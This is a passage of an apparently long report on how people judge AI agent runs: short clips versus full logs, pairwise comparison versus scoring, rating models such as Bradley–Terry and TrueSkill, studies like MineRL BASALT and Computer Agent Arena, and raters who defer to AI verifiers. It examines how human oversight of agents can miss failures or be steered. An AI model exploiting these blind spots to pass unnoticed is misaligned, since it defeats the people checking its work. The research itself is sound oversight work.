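The workers' explanations show how a single clip can mislead. In one HIGHLIGHTS clip, the best agent moved back and forth between logs, and several workers described it as indecisive. Something similar happened in a second experiment, in which 45 workers compared simulated drivers. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of a driver trained to keep its distance from other cars happened to show it in the bottom lane, and workers did poorly when asked to compare it with a driver trained to use that lane. DISAGREEMENTS had a similar problem with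 another pair of drivers. Some of its clips showed a driver in an empty lane, where it could go fast and seemed not to care about keeping its distance.

An unlucky set of clips misleads everyone who watches it, so showing different people different clips helps where adding raters doesn't. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes this precaution for randomly chosen clips, with ten sets for a driving task and five for Pacman. Another option is to mix kinds of moments. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several such mixtures, including one with equal numbers of the agent's high points and low points.

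People can learn something from well-chosen clips when agents behave very differently. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gave 192 people on Prolific either a HIGHLIGHTS video or a text summary written by a language model, then asked which of three short videos showed the same agent. The agents had to unlock a door. One headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random. Both groups beat the one-in-three success rate expected from guessing. Their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference.

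These methods are hard to apply to today's web and coding agents. HIGHLIGHTS needs numerical estimates of each action's worth, which language-model agents don't normally produce. DISAGREEMENTS also has to rewind the environment, which is impossible on a live website after an agent has sent an email. Selection based on the agent's own estimates may also leave out a dangerous step if the agent doesn't recognize the danger.

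### Thin slices of teaching

Psychologists studied brief clips of people long before researchers studied clips of agents. A *thin slice* is a short sample of behavior, usually less than five minutes. In 1992, Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal combined 38 results on how well judgments of thin slices predicted outcomes in clinical and social psychology. The average correlation was 0.39, and judgments based on less than half a minute of behavior were not significantly less accurate than those based on four or five minutes.

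Their best-known experiment, from 1993, used silent video of 13 university teachers. Nine undergraduates watched three ten-second clips of each teacher and rated qualities such as confidence and warmth. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.76 with the end-of-semester evaluations by the teachers' own students. Ratings of clips only two seconds long were also strongly related to such evaluations.

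Student evaluations partly reflect the teacher's manner, which is visible in nearly any clip. How much students learn is harder to predict from a clip. In 2011, Michael Strong and colleagues reported three experiments in which people watched videos of teachers whose effect on test scores was already known. The judges agreed with one another but were poor at identifying the effective teachers, and experienced judges did no better. Raters of agent clips could make the same mistake by taking a confident, orderly manner as a sign that the task is going well.

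Research on classroom observation also compares longer clips with extra observers. In 2013, Andrew Ho and Thomas Kane found that scores from 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores from a full lesson, with a third of the viewing time or less. If a full lesson gives a reliability of 0.5 and 15 minutes gives 0.3, the earlier formula for averaging raters gives three observers who each watch 15 minutes a combined reliability of 3 × 0.3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.56. That is slightly better than one observer watching the whole lesson, for about the same total viewing time.

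Longer segments, however, sometimes work better than very short ones. In 2014, Andrew Mashburn and colleagues compared ways of dividing up 40-minute lessons and found that two 20-minute segments shown in random order gave the most reliable and valid scores. The random order probably helped because an observer's impression of one part of a lesson can carry over to the next.

The case for many observers and short clips depends on the rated quality staying fairly steady. A teacher who explains things clearly at the start of a lesson probably does so later as well, so each clip samples the same thing. But an agent can work competently for 96 steps and then make a mistake that ruins the task. More clips of competent work would make the raters' average score more reliable without making it a better guide to whether the task succeeded.

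### Matching the clip to the question

Clips are therefore best suited to qualities that recur throughout a run or are fully visible in a single moment.

| Question | Can a clip answer it? | What the rater also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's style tidy or clumsy? | Usually | Clips from several parts of the run |
| Which agent is more skilled at a repeated action? | Often, if they differ enough | Clips of both agents in similar situations |
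| Was this particular action unsafe? | Often, if the harm is visible | The user's instructions and any permission given earlier |
| Was the whole run safe? | No | Every step that could have done harm |
| Did the agent complete the task? | Only if the clip shows the final result | The goal, with all its conditions |
| Did an early action cause harm later? | No, unless the clip covers both | The steps that connect them |

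Judging safety from clips needs the most care. If a clip shows an agent deleting a folder of the user's photographs, a rater can reasonably flag it, and someone else can check whether the user had asked for this. But a clip in which nothing bad happens is evidence only about the steps it shows. Researchers who combine many such verdicts into a safety score for the whole agent assume that the steps raters didn't see are like the ones they saw. That assumption is least likely to hold for rare and serious failures.

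Some short recordings avoid these problems because the task is short. In DeepMind's playroom, a 75-second recording could show an instruction and the whole attempt to carry it out. For a 145-step run, a researcher could get some of this benefit by showing every rater the goal and the final state along with the clip. Raters would still not see the rest of the run, so questions about the outcome and about particular steps may need different recordings. One group could judge success from the final state and supporting evidence, while another watches clips and reports only whether anything went wrong in them.

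## Comparing two runs or scoring one

Whether raters watch a whole run or a clip, the wording of the question limits what a developer can learn from their answers. Many researchers ask which of two runs is better because this seems, and often is, easier than scoring one run. However, the answer doesn't show whether either run was good.

### Five ways to ask for a verdict

The common formats place different demands on a rater's memory.

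| Format | What the rater decides | What the rater has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the run achieved the goal | The goal, its conditions and anything that broke them |
| Numerical score | How good the run was, say from 1 to 10 | The whole run, and what each score meant on earlier runs |
| Rubric | Whether the run met each listed criterion | The evidence for each criterion |
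| Pairwise comparison | Which of two runs was better | Both runs |
| Continuous feedback | How well the agent is doing at this moment | The last few seconds, and how the rater has used the scale so far |

A numerical score depends on the rater's own standard, so a rater who gives one run an 8 has to remember twenty runs later what an 8 meant. In a comparison, the other run serves as the standard, but the rater must remember one run while watching the other, or divide attention between two videos playing side by side. With a rubric, the rater has less to remember, though someone has to think of the criteria in advance. Continuous feedback requires the least memory, but the rater scores an action before seeing its results.

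### From comparisons to ratings

Researchers usually convert comparisons into ratings with a statistical model. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each agent a single number, its strength. The probability that a rater prefers agent A's run to agent B's is

P(A over B) = e^(strength of A) / (e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The formula has the same form as the one for choices between clips, but uses an agent's strength instead of a clip's score.

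The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two strengths, so it can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, each preference has odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these odds and predicts that raters will prefer A to C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used this model to rank 12 agents from 2024 and 2025. People submitted their own computer tasks, watched two anonymous agents attempt each one on identical virtual machines, and chose the better agent or declared a tie. The ranking counts a tie as half a win for each agent. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 70-point gap means a 60–40 preference. The top agent scored 1,167 and the bottom one 829, so the model predicts that raters would prefer the top agent about seven times in eight.

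*TrueSkill*, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006 for matching players in online games, gives each agent an average, which is the best estimate of its skill, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's average and lowers the loser's, and the changes are larger when the win is surprising. A draw moves the two averages closer together.

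On TrueSkill's usual scale, a new agent starts with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. If two new agents are compared and draws are impossible, the winner's average rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to about 7.2. If many earlier comparisons had already reduced both standard deviations to 1, the same win would move each average by only 0.13.

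Milani and colleagues recommend TrueSkill over Elo for Minecraft agents partly because Elo gives no estimate of uncertainty. But researchers can add one. *Computer Agent Arena* repeatedly drew random samples from its votes, recalculated the ratings each time and used the spread of the results as a confidence interval.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose raters choose agent A in 60% of comparisons with agent B. The number of independent comparisons needed for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50% is

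n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.2

so 93 comparisons are enough. But this applies when the observed share is 60%. If people's true preference is 60%, the observed share will fall below that about half the time, so a study with 93 comparisons has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, it needs about 194.

These figures leave out draws. If 44% of answers are draws, researchers need about 167 answers to get 93 decisive ones, and if 80% are draws, they need 465. The comparisons also have to be independent. If 93 people all judge the same two videos, their answers can show which video people prefer, but the agent in that video may have had a lucky run.

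### The Minecraft competitions

The largest of these studies to use crowdworkers comes from MineRL BASALT, the Minecraft competitions mentioned earlier. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first competition, in which a small group of hired contractors (the acknowledgments name eight) made thousands of comparisons. The top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, well ahead of the fourth at 0.05. The organizers thought that repeating the evaluation could plausibly change the order of the top three. The public leaderboard shown during the competition had too few evaluations to be reliable, and the final ranking looked completely different from it.

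For the 2022 competition, the organizers replaced the contractors with the 65 screened crowdworkers. Each comparison covered one of four tasks, and the two videos always showed runs from the same starting world. This matters because an agent that starts beside a cave has an easier job than one that starts far from one. TrueSkill selected the pairs whose comparison would reduce uncertainty the most. The workers answered specific questions about each pair, chose the better player overall or declared a draw, and explained the choice in at least 100 characters.

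After discarding the 417 poor answers, about 12% of the total, the organizers had 3,049 left.

| Task | Time limit for the agent | Valid answers | Draws | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 minutes | 722 | 28% | 5.0 minutes |
| Make a waterfall and take a picture of it | 5 minutes | 682 | 31% | 4.9 minutes |
| Build an animal pen in a village | 5 minutes | 914 | 44% | 5.3 minutes |
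| Build a house in the village's style | 12 minutes | 731 | 44% | 6.3 minutes |

The organizers paid $3.75 per answer and expected each to take 15 minutes, but workers took about five minutes on average. For the house task, five minutes is roughly half the time limit for a single run. Being paid per answer gave workers a reason to hurry, but this average doesn't prove that anyone skipped ahead, because some agents may have finished early and workers could play both videos at once.

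Even 3,049 answers were few for 17 players, which make 136 possible pairs, so each pair received fewer than six answers per task on average. TrueSkill can still produce a ranking because each comparison of A with C also gives some information about how A compares with B. The answers also weren't fully independent, because about ten workers gave more than 100 each and together supplied at least a third of the total.

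### Why draws became less common

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* reports that 80% of the answers in 2021 were draws. In 2022, the rate was between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The organizers see the drop as support for their new setup, but acknowledge that the change from contractors to crowdworkers may explain it.

The agents had changed as well. In 2022, teams could build on a model that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos, so their agents could move around the world competently. The agents differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted, so raters had more ways to tell them apart.

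The 2022 pool also included the two human players and the random agent. If the organizers had chosen pairs evenly, a third of the pairs would have involved at least one of these three. If raters had picked a winner in all of those and still called 80% of the other pairs draws, the overall draw rate would have fallen to about 54%. The organizers didn't choose pairs evenly, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that easier pairs could account for much of the fall in draws.

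A lower draw rate doesn't mean the answers were more accurate. If two agents both stand still for three minutes, a draw is the right answer, and a worker who picks one at random adds noise while making the data look more informative.

The direct test of consistency would be how often two workers gave the same answer about the same pair of videos. Milani and colleagues, who published the 2022 answers as the BEDD dataset, do not report this. They suggest checking instead whether the random agent does badly on everything except avoiding harm, which is a weaker test. That agent finished last overall, so the workers were not answering at random, but this can't show whether they were consistent about agents of similar ability.

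### Pass or fail, rated once or five times

DeepMind has mostly used pass-or-fail verdicts. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Standardised Test Suite for the virtual playroom. The suite replays the beginning of a recorded interaction between two people, such as a request to touch a particular candle with a pillow. The agent then takes over and tries to finish the task. It makes ten attempts at each of 160 scenarios, and annotators mark when each attempt first succeeds or fails.

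The researchers mixed in recordings with known answers and found that annotators' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, was close to 90%. The resulting ranking of agents correlated at 0.81 with a ranking from live sessions, in which people gave the agents instructions and judged the results. The recorded test took less than a sixth of the human time that the live sessions did.

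An error rate of 10% has little effect on how agents rank but distorts their measured success rates more. If annotators misjudge one success in ten and one failure in ten, agents with true success rates of 80%, 60% and 50% will stay in the same order but appear to succeed 74%, 58% and 50% of the time.

Some errors were systematic. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by human players that annotators had marked as failures, and traced 41 of them to the annotation. Eleven were plain mistakes, 15 came from overly strict standards and 15 from ambiguity, such as whether an object was pink. One annotator might reject a row of potted plants because some had fallen over. The review covered only attempts marked as failures, so it could not find failures that annotators had passed.

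The same effort can also go into rating each video several times, as *SIMA 2* did when it collected five ratings per video. Whether this is better than judging more runs depends on the purpose. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 80% of the time, raters are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, and the budget allows 1,600 ratings.

| How the ratings are spent | Expected measured success rate | Typical random error |
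|---|---|---|
| One rating for each of 1,600 runs | 74% | 1.1 points |
| Five ratings for each of 320 runs, majority decides | 79% | 2.3 points |

Judging more runs gives a steadier measured success rate for ranking agents. Having several raters judge each run brings that rate closer to the true one, and is also better when each verdict will serve as a label for a particular run. The SIMA team added side-by-side comparisons to its pass-or-fail verdicts.

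### Scores given while watching

A rater's standard can change during a session of continuous feedback, a problem that pass-or-fail verdicts largely avoid. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined scores from 50 people who had watched agents learn three visual tasks, including a search for treasure, and had continually rated them between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per task. When Ji and Chen grouped moments that looked alike, they found that the same person had often given them very different scores.

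They attribute this to people expecting more as the agent learns. Suppose a rater gives an agent 0.5 for exploring in the first minute. By the ninth minute, the rater gives exploring −0.2 and heading for the treasure 0.3. A system that learns from the raw scores will rank early exploring above heading for the treasure. If it uses only the order of scores given close together, it will rank heading for the treasure higher, which is more sensible.

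Ji and Chen therefore converted the scores into comparisons by taking ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and comparing every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. They counted a pair as a tie if its scores differed by less than 5% of the scale. For the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons did better on all three tasks than agents trained on the raw scores. With all 50 people, the agents trained on comparisons did slightly worse on the treasure search, but combining the reward models learned from different people's scores removed this disadvantage.

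The evidence that standards drifted consists of plots and examples rather than a measured rate. Two moments that look alike can also deserve different scores, such as an agent's first and fifth searches of the same room. The results suggest that the order of nearby scores is more useful than their exact values, but they don't show that people are better at comparing than at scoring, because nobody in the study was asked to compare anything.

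### Is comparing more reliable than scoring?

The best argument for comparing two runs is that it cancels out differences in strictness between raters. One rater may give two runs 4 and 6 while another gives them 7 and 9, but both prefer the second run. The gap in strictness between the two surgeons who rated operations would not have mattered if they had only compared videos.

Suppose one run is truly a point better than another. Suppose also that raters' impressions of a run vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that raters differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If one person judges both runs, the better run is rated higher 76% of the time. If a different person scores each run, it is rated higher 65% of the time.

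But the 76% also applies if one person scores both runs separately and a researcher subtracts the scores, as long as the person's standard stays fixed. In this example, the gain comes from having the same rater judge both runs, and the wording of the question makes no difference. Asking for a direct comparison helps further only if the rater's standard drifts between runs or the scale is too coarse to record a small difference.

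*Computer Agent Arena* offers a more direct test because its users both marked each agent's work as correct, partially correct or wrong and said which agent they preferred. The users were 821 people hired through Prolific, who had experience with AI chatbots, and 237 members of the public. As a check, three annotators independently labeled a sample of 100 runs. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference.

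This result is evidence against the idea that comparing two runs is always more reliable, but the difference and the sample are too small to show that verdicts on correctness are more reliable. "Which agent was better?" is a vaguer question than "Did the agent do what you asked?", and that vagueness may outweigh the benefit of having a second run to compare against.

Agreement figures can also make comparison look less reliable than it is. If researchers choose the pairs whose order is least certain, as the BASALT organizers did, raters will mostly see close cases and disagree more often than they would about random pairs. Two studies with equally good raters could therefore report very different levels of agreement.

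Comparison has a clearer advantage when nearly every run would get the same verdict. In 2021, no team made much progress on building a house, so a pass-or-fail test might have given every agent a score near zero. Raters comparing two unfinished houses can still favor the one that has walls. Milani and colleagues prefer comparison because it is hard to know what score a partly completed task deserves.

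### Two bad runs, and runs that fail differently

When both runs fail, raters have to choose the one that failed less badly. One BASALT worker explained that one player could not climb a mountainside, while the other hadn't finished either but "at least they seemed to know how to navigate". This comparison helps a researcher who wants to know which agent is closer to success, but neither run gives a user the waterfall they wanted.

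A tie can also mean that both runs were good, that both were bad, or that the rater couldn't tell. On the BASALT form, workers were told to choose "Draw" when asked which waterfall location was better if neither player had made a waterfall, so that answer could mean two equally good locations or no waterfalls at all. Separate options for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" would distinguish these cases, though a standard Bradley–Terry model would still treat them all as ties.

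Runs that fail in different ways are harder to compare. One agent might build an ugly house that harms nobody, while another builds an attractive one with blocks taken from a neighbor's wall. Raters who notice both problems can still disagree about which is worse.

A single scale of strength may not exist in such cases, for example if raters care about three things and choose whichever run is better on two of them.

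| | Speed | Appearance | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Run B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Run C | Worst | Best | Middle |

If raters prefer run A to run B, B to C, and C to A, the Bradley–Terry model can't represent the cycle. With equal numbers of votes, it will give all three runs the same strength, even though no individual comparison was close.

Asking about each criterion separately can reveal differences that a single overall rating would not. BASALT workers answered four to seven comparative questions on each pair, along with direct questions such as whether a player had made a waterfall. The winning team's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. However, the specific questions came before the overall one, so they may have influenced what workers counted as "better".

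In *Computer Agent Arena*, whether an agent completed the task was the best predictor of users' preferences. But among 100 cases selected for examination, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to correct its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions also won more often than those that asked none or many. When both agents succeeded, neither speed nor the number of steps had a consistent effect. Developers who want to know only whether the work was correct should therefore ask raters that directly, because preferences also reflect how the agent behaved.

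### The cost of watching two runs

To compare runs, a rater has to review two of them for each judgment. With short Minecraft videos, this adds little time. If each log takes 30 to 40 minutes to review, one comparison takes an hour or more, and the rater may forget details of the first log by the end of the second. Playing videos side by side relies less on memory but makes it easier to miss a brief event in one of them.

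A rater who watches two runs to compare them could instead give each one a pass-or-fail verdict in the same viewing time. If the verdicts differ, they also show which run was better. If they match, the researcher learns whether both runs succeeded or both failed, which a tie in a comparison would not reveal. A comparison adds information only when the runs have the same outcome but differ in quality.

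Comparing every pair of runs quickly becomes impractical. With 17 players and ten starting worlds, each BASALT task had about 170 videos, but 1,360 possible pairs from the same world. Choosing informative pairs reduced the work to an average of 762 answers per task. Workers still viewed each video about nine times on average, which would have been enough to judge each run individually nine times.

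### Better, but good enough?

Even a perfectly reliable ranking of agents doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable. Suppose raters prefer a successful run to a failed one and declare a tie when both succeed or both fail. The table shows what they would report about two pairs of agents.

| True success rates | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 20% | 8% | 18% | 74% |
| A 80%, B 90% | 8% | 18% | 74% |

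The results are identical, so we cannot determine from these answers whether B fails four times in five or once in ten, whichever statistical model we use. More raters or more careful viewing would not help.

As Shah and colleagues point out, scores based on comparisons have no meaning outside the group of agents that raters compared. The rise in the BASALT winner's score from 0.67 in 2021 to 0.73 in 2022 therefore does not show that the winning agents improved. In *Computer Agent Arena*, users' separate verdicts on correctness showed that the top-ranked agent completed only 52.0% of its tasks correctly, which the ranking alone could not have shown.

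Researchers can get both kinds of information by asking raters for a pass-or-fail verdict on each run as well as a preference. They can also include reference runs among the comparisons. The 2022 competition did this with human players, whose scores, both above 2, showed that the winning agent was far below skilled human play. A barely acceptable run would be a more useful reference for deciding whether to rely on an agent, but someone would first have to judge that run on its own.

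## Raters helped by AI

An AI model that has read the whole log can help a rater decide whether a long run was acceptable. The model may point out an error the rater would have missed. But it can also be wrong, and may then lead every rater to the same mistake.

### Four kinds of help

The kinds of help differ in how much of the judging the model does before the rater starts. The examples are hypothetical and apply each kind to the Fort Lauderdale trip.

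| Kind of help | Example | How it can inform | How it can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation summary | Steps 73 to 83 compare lodging and choose an apartment | Shows where the agent made each decision | The rater skips parts that sound routine |
| Pointer to evidence | A link from the budget to the search result at step 72 | Saves searching but leaves the judgment to the rater | The model chooses which evidence the rater sees |
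| Flagged error | Step 73 treats a nightly price as the price of the whole stay | Gives the rater a specific claim to check | The rater checks only the flagged steps |
| Full verdict | The run failed because the trip is over budget | Offers a conclusion the rater might not have reached | The rater can adopt it without looking at the run |

Psychologists call people's tendency to rely too much on automated output *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation found both kinds with older systems that did not use AI. A rater could make an error of omission if a summary leaves out the misread price, or an error of commission if they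 accept a false flag.

AI help is safer when the rater can easily check it. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A rater can check the flag at step 73 by opening that step and looking up the pricing rule. When the helper reports no errors, the rater has no specific step to check, so the helper's false acceptances are harder to catch than its false rejections.

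### Before and after the verifier's verdict

The most detailed test with agent runs is CUAVerifierBench, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026. It contains human verdicts on 106 runs in which Fara-7B, a small computer-use model, attempted tasks on websites. Contractors from Browserbase judged the runs after ten practice runs, with at least two contractors judging each one.

The annotators first judged the run's outcome and process without seeing any AI verdict, using the task, the recording and a rubric with no scores filled in. They then saw the verdict, rubric scores and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, the researchers' own automated judge, and said whether they agreed with it. The first stage still involved some AI help, because the verifier had written the rubric and so influenced what the annotators looked for.

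After the reveal, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgments (16.6%). Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure and agreed with the verifier. Two more were from failure to success and also agreed with it, while only one disagreed. The annotators also changed 25 process judgments, 24 of them toward the verifier's judgment.

One annotator described what had changed their mind in two runs. In the first, the agent was searching for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the result because the agent had applied the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same filtered list. In the second, the agent found the names of Brooklyn neighborhood maps on the transit authority's website but never gave the list to the user.

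A third task concerned UPS pickup locations. The agent listed services that sounded normal for UPS, and the annotator gave it credit. The annotator then rechecked the screenshots, found none of those services in them, and admitted to sometimes "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". In a fourth task, the agent filtered for weekly house cleaning on one platform but recommended a cleaner from another source, with no evidence that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

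### Did the annotators agree more afterwards?

Rosset and colleagues write that the annotators' agreement on outcomes "improves slightly" after the reveal, but the kappa they quote falls from 0.57 to 0.53. Their detailed results show that raw agreement did rise.

| | Before the reveal | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree on the outcome | 79.6%, kappa 0.57 | 82.5%, kappa 0.53 |
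| Two annotators agree on the process | 72.8%, kappa 0.45 | 72.8%, kappa 0.40 |
| Annotators' combined outcome label matches the verifier | 79%, kappa 0.39 | 91%, kappa 0.63 |

Raw agreement on outcomes could rise while kappa fell because the annotators passed fewer runs after the reveal. Solving the kappa formula for the pass rate gives about 39% before the reveal and 25% after, which is consistent with the number of changed judgments. The lower pass rate raised the agreement expected by chance by about ten percentage points, while raw agreement rose by only three.

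With AI help, annotators agreed more on failures but less on successes. If one annotator failed a run, the probability that the other did too rose from about 83% to 88%. If one passed a run, the probability that the other did too fell from about 74% to 65%. The claim of a slight improvement is therefore true of raw agreement but not of kappa. The rise in raw agreement is also tiny, since the annotators disagreed on 18 of the 103 runs with AI help and 21 without it.

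The annotators' combined label came to agree with the verifier's verdicts much more often, although the annotators' agreement with each other barely increased.

### Corrected or deferring

One explanation is that the verifier corrected the annotators by showing them failures they had overlooked. The examples support this, because anyone can check whether the list includes a cheaper Porsche, and the annotator went back to the UPS screenshots. People who judge agents' work without help also tend to be lenient, so many of the annotators' original pass verdicts were probably wrong.

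The other explanation is that the annotators deferred to a detailed and confident verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. The procedure may have encouraged deference, because it asked annotators whether they agreed with the verifier instead of having them judge the run from scratch.

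The direction of the changes does not show whether the annotators simply deferred to the verifier. The published error rates imply that the annotators' combined label initially conflicted with the verifier's verdict on about 22 runs. In about 18 of these, the verifier had failed a run that the annotators passed, so annotators who simply deferred would also have changed their labels mostly from success to failure. But they did not always defer, since the combined label still conflicted with the verifier's verdict on about 9% of runs after the reveal.

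Some annotators may have changed their verdicts because they had learned how to apply the researchers' guidelines, rather than because they had corrected a factual error or deferred to the AI. The run with the pickup locations, for example, failed because the guidelines penalize claims that nothing on screen supports, even if the locations really offer the services that the agent listed.

Raters' accuracy could clearly improve even if they checked nothing themselves. If raters are right 80% of the time on their own and the verifier is right 90% of the time, raters who copy all its verdicts will improve to 90%.

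### What deliberately wrong verdicts would show

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving raters some deliberately wrong AI verdicts. They would need to know the correct verdict for each run from independent evidence, such as the final state of the software. Suppose raters initially disagree with the AI on 40 runs where it is right and 40 where it is wrong.

| | Switch when the AI is right | Switch when the AI is wrong |
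|---|---|---|
| Raters who check the evidence | 30 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Raters who defer | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The two groups differ only in how they respond to wrong verdicts. The wrong verdicts would need plausible reasons, because raters could easily reject verdicts with careless ones. A third group should judge the runs a second time without AI help, since people may notice new things on a second look even without it.

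None of the agent studies described here ran this test. The closest is *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and analyzed 26 of these. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't say they had altered its scores.

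Participants expressed clear disagreement with 44% of the planted wrong scores and with 10% of the correct ones. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

It is less clear whether the wrong scores changed participants' own ratings. Participants revised 21% of their 312 ratings on items with planted errors. Dong and colleagues report that 17% moved toward the planted error and away from the reference label. They describe this as a share of the revised ratings, which would be about 11 ratings, but they compare it with a 16% rate of helpful changes, which is a share of all ratings on items where the AI was correct. If the 17% is instead a share of all 312 ratings, about 53 moved the wrong way, and participants followed wrong scores about as readily as right ones.

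The revisions where the AI was right fell on only about 15 of the 80 items, which implies that roughly nine in ten of the 12 participants changed their rating on each of those items. That would be surprising if they had worked independently.

With the AI's unaltered scores, participants' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The reference labels for this comparison came from a researcher who had seen the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against labels built only from the participants' unaided ratings. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

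The AI caught at least one mistake that all 12 participants had missed. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers hired through Prolific checked whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. Separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, and one group had no help. The researchers had high-quality labels for every sentence, so they could see what happened when the fact-checker was wrong, even though they had not planted errors.

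The main analysis covers 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker was right on only about 60% of them, so the raters had good reason not to follow it blindly.

| What the rater saw | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

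The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more than other kinds of assistance when the AI was right, but made their judgments worse when it was wrong, even though the instructions warned that the information could be misleading. This is consistent with raters partly deferring to the AI. Quoted evidence helped less but did no detectable harm, possibly because it was still useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing raters two opposing arguments did not significantly help or harm their judgments.

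By a later round, as raters gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer helped them on the difficult ones. The version that included reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence now made them less accurate overall.

A long agent run takes much more work to check than a sentence, so pointers to evidence should save raters more time, but raters may also be more tempted to accept a verdict. Evidence may also lose some of its advantage when it comes with signs of approval, such as green check marks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface with these marks, and it raised confidence without making verdicts meaningfully more accurate.

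Another precaution is to have raters commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It also preserves the unaided verdict, so researchers can measure how much raters change it after seeing the AI's. In CUAVerifierBench, however, raters committed first and nearly all their changes were still toward the verifier's verdict. This precaution also saves no time, because raters still have to review the run first.

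### Judging only the errors an AI has flagged

Raters can save more time by reviewing an AI judge's criticisms instead of the whole run. Pisupati and colleagues used this approach to build Counsel, a collection of human verdicts on flagged errors in 225 runs. The agents handled customer requests for a simulated shop or analyzed data by writing code. Three AI judges checked the runs step by step, using only the record up to each step, and explained each error they found.

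Three experienced data scientists, who could see the whole run, then labeled each of the judge's flags as right about both the step and the reason, right about the step but not the reason, or wrong altogether. They agreed well, with an alpha of 0.78, on an initial batch of 15 runs that all three labeled. After that, only one person labeled each run.

Of 1,131 flags, 49% were fully right, 26% had the right step but poor reasoning, and 25% should not have been raised.

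| AI judge | Flags | Right step | Right step and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

Pisupati and colleagues report about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge, slightly more than these combined counts give for any of the three.

The percentages measure precision, the share of flags that were right. They cannot measure recall, the share of all errors that a judge found, because nobody searched the unflagged steps for errors and runs with no flags were left out. Suppose a run contains ten errors and a judge flags four steps, three of them correctly. The judge's precision is 75%, but its recall is 30%, and a person who reviews just the four flags would miss the other seven errors.

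Comparing judges can at least show that one of them missed errors. Qwen had the highest precision, but it correctly identified only 216 steps with errors, while GPT-OSS with high reasoning effort identified 362. If the data scientists labeled the flags consistently, Qwen must have missed at least 146 real errors. The comparison can't show errors that all three judges missed. To find those, someone would have to review a random sample of unflagged steps and of runs without flags.

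Counsel also does not show whether its annotators deferred to the AI. They rejected a quarter of the flags, but the researchers did not insert false flags to see how many the annotators would accept.

### How closely automated judges match people

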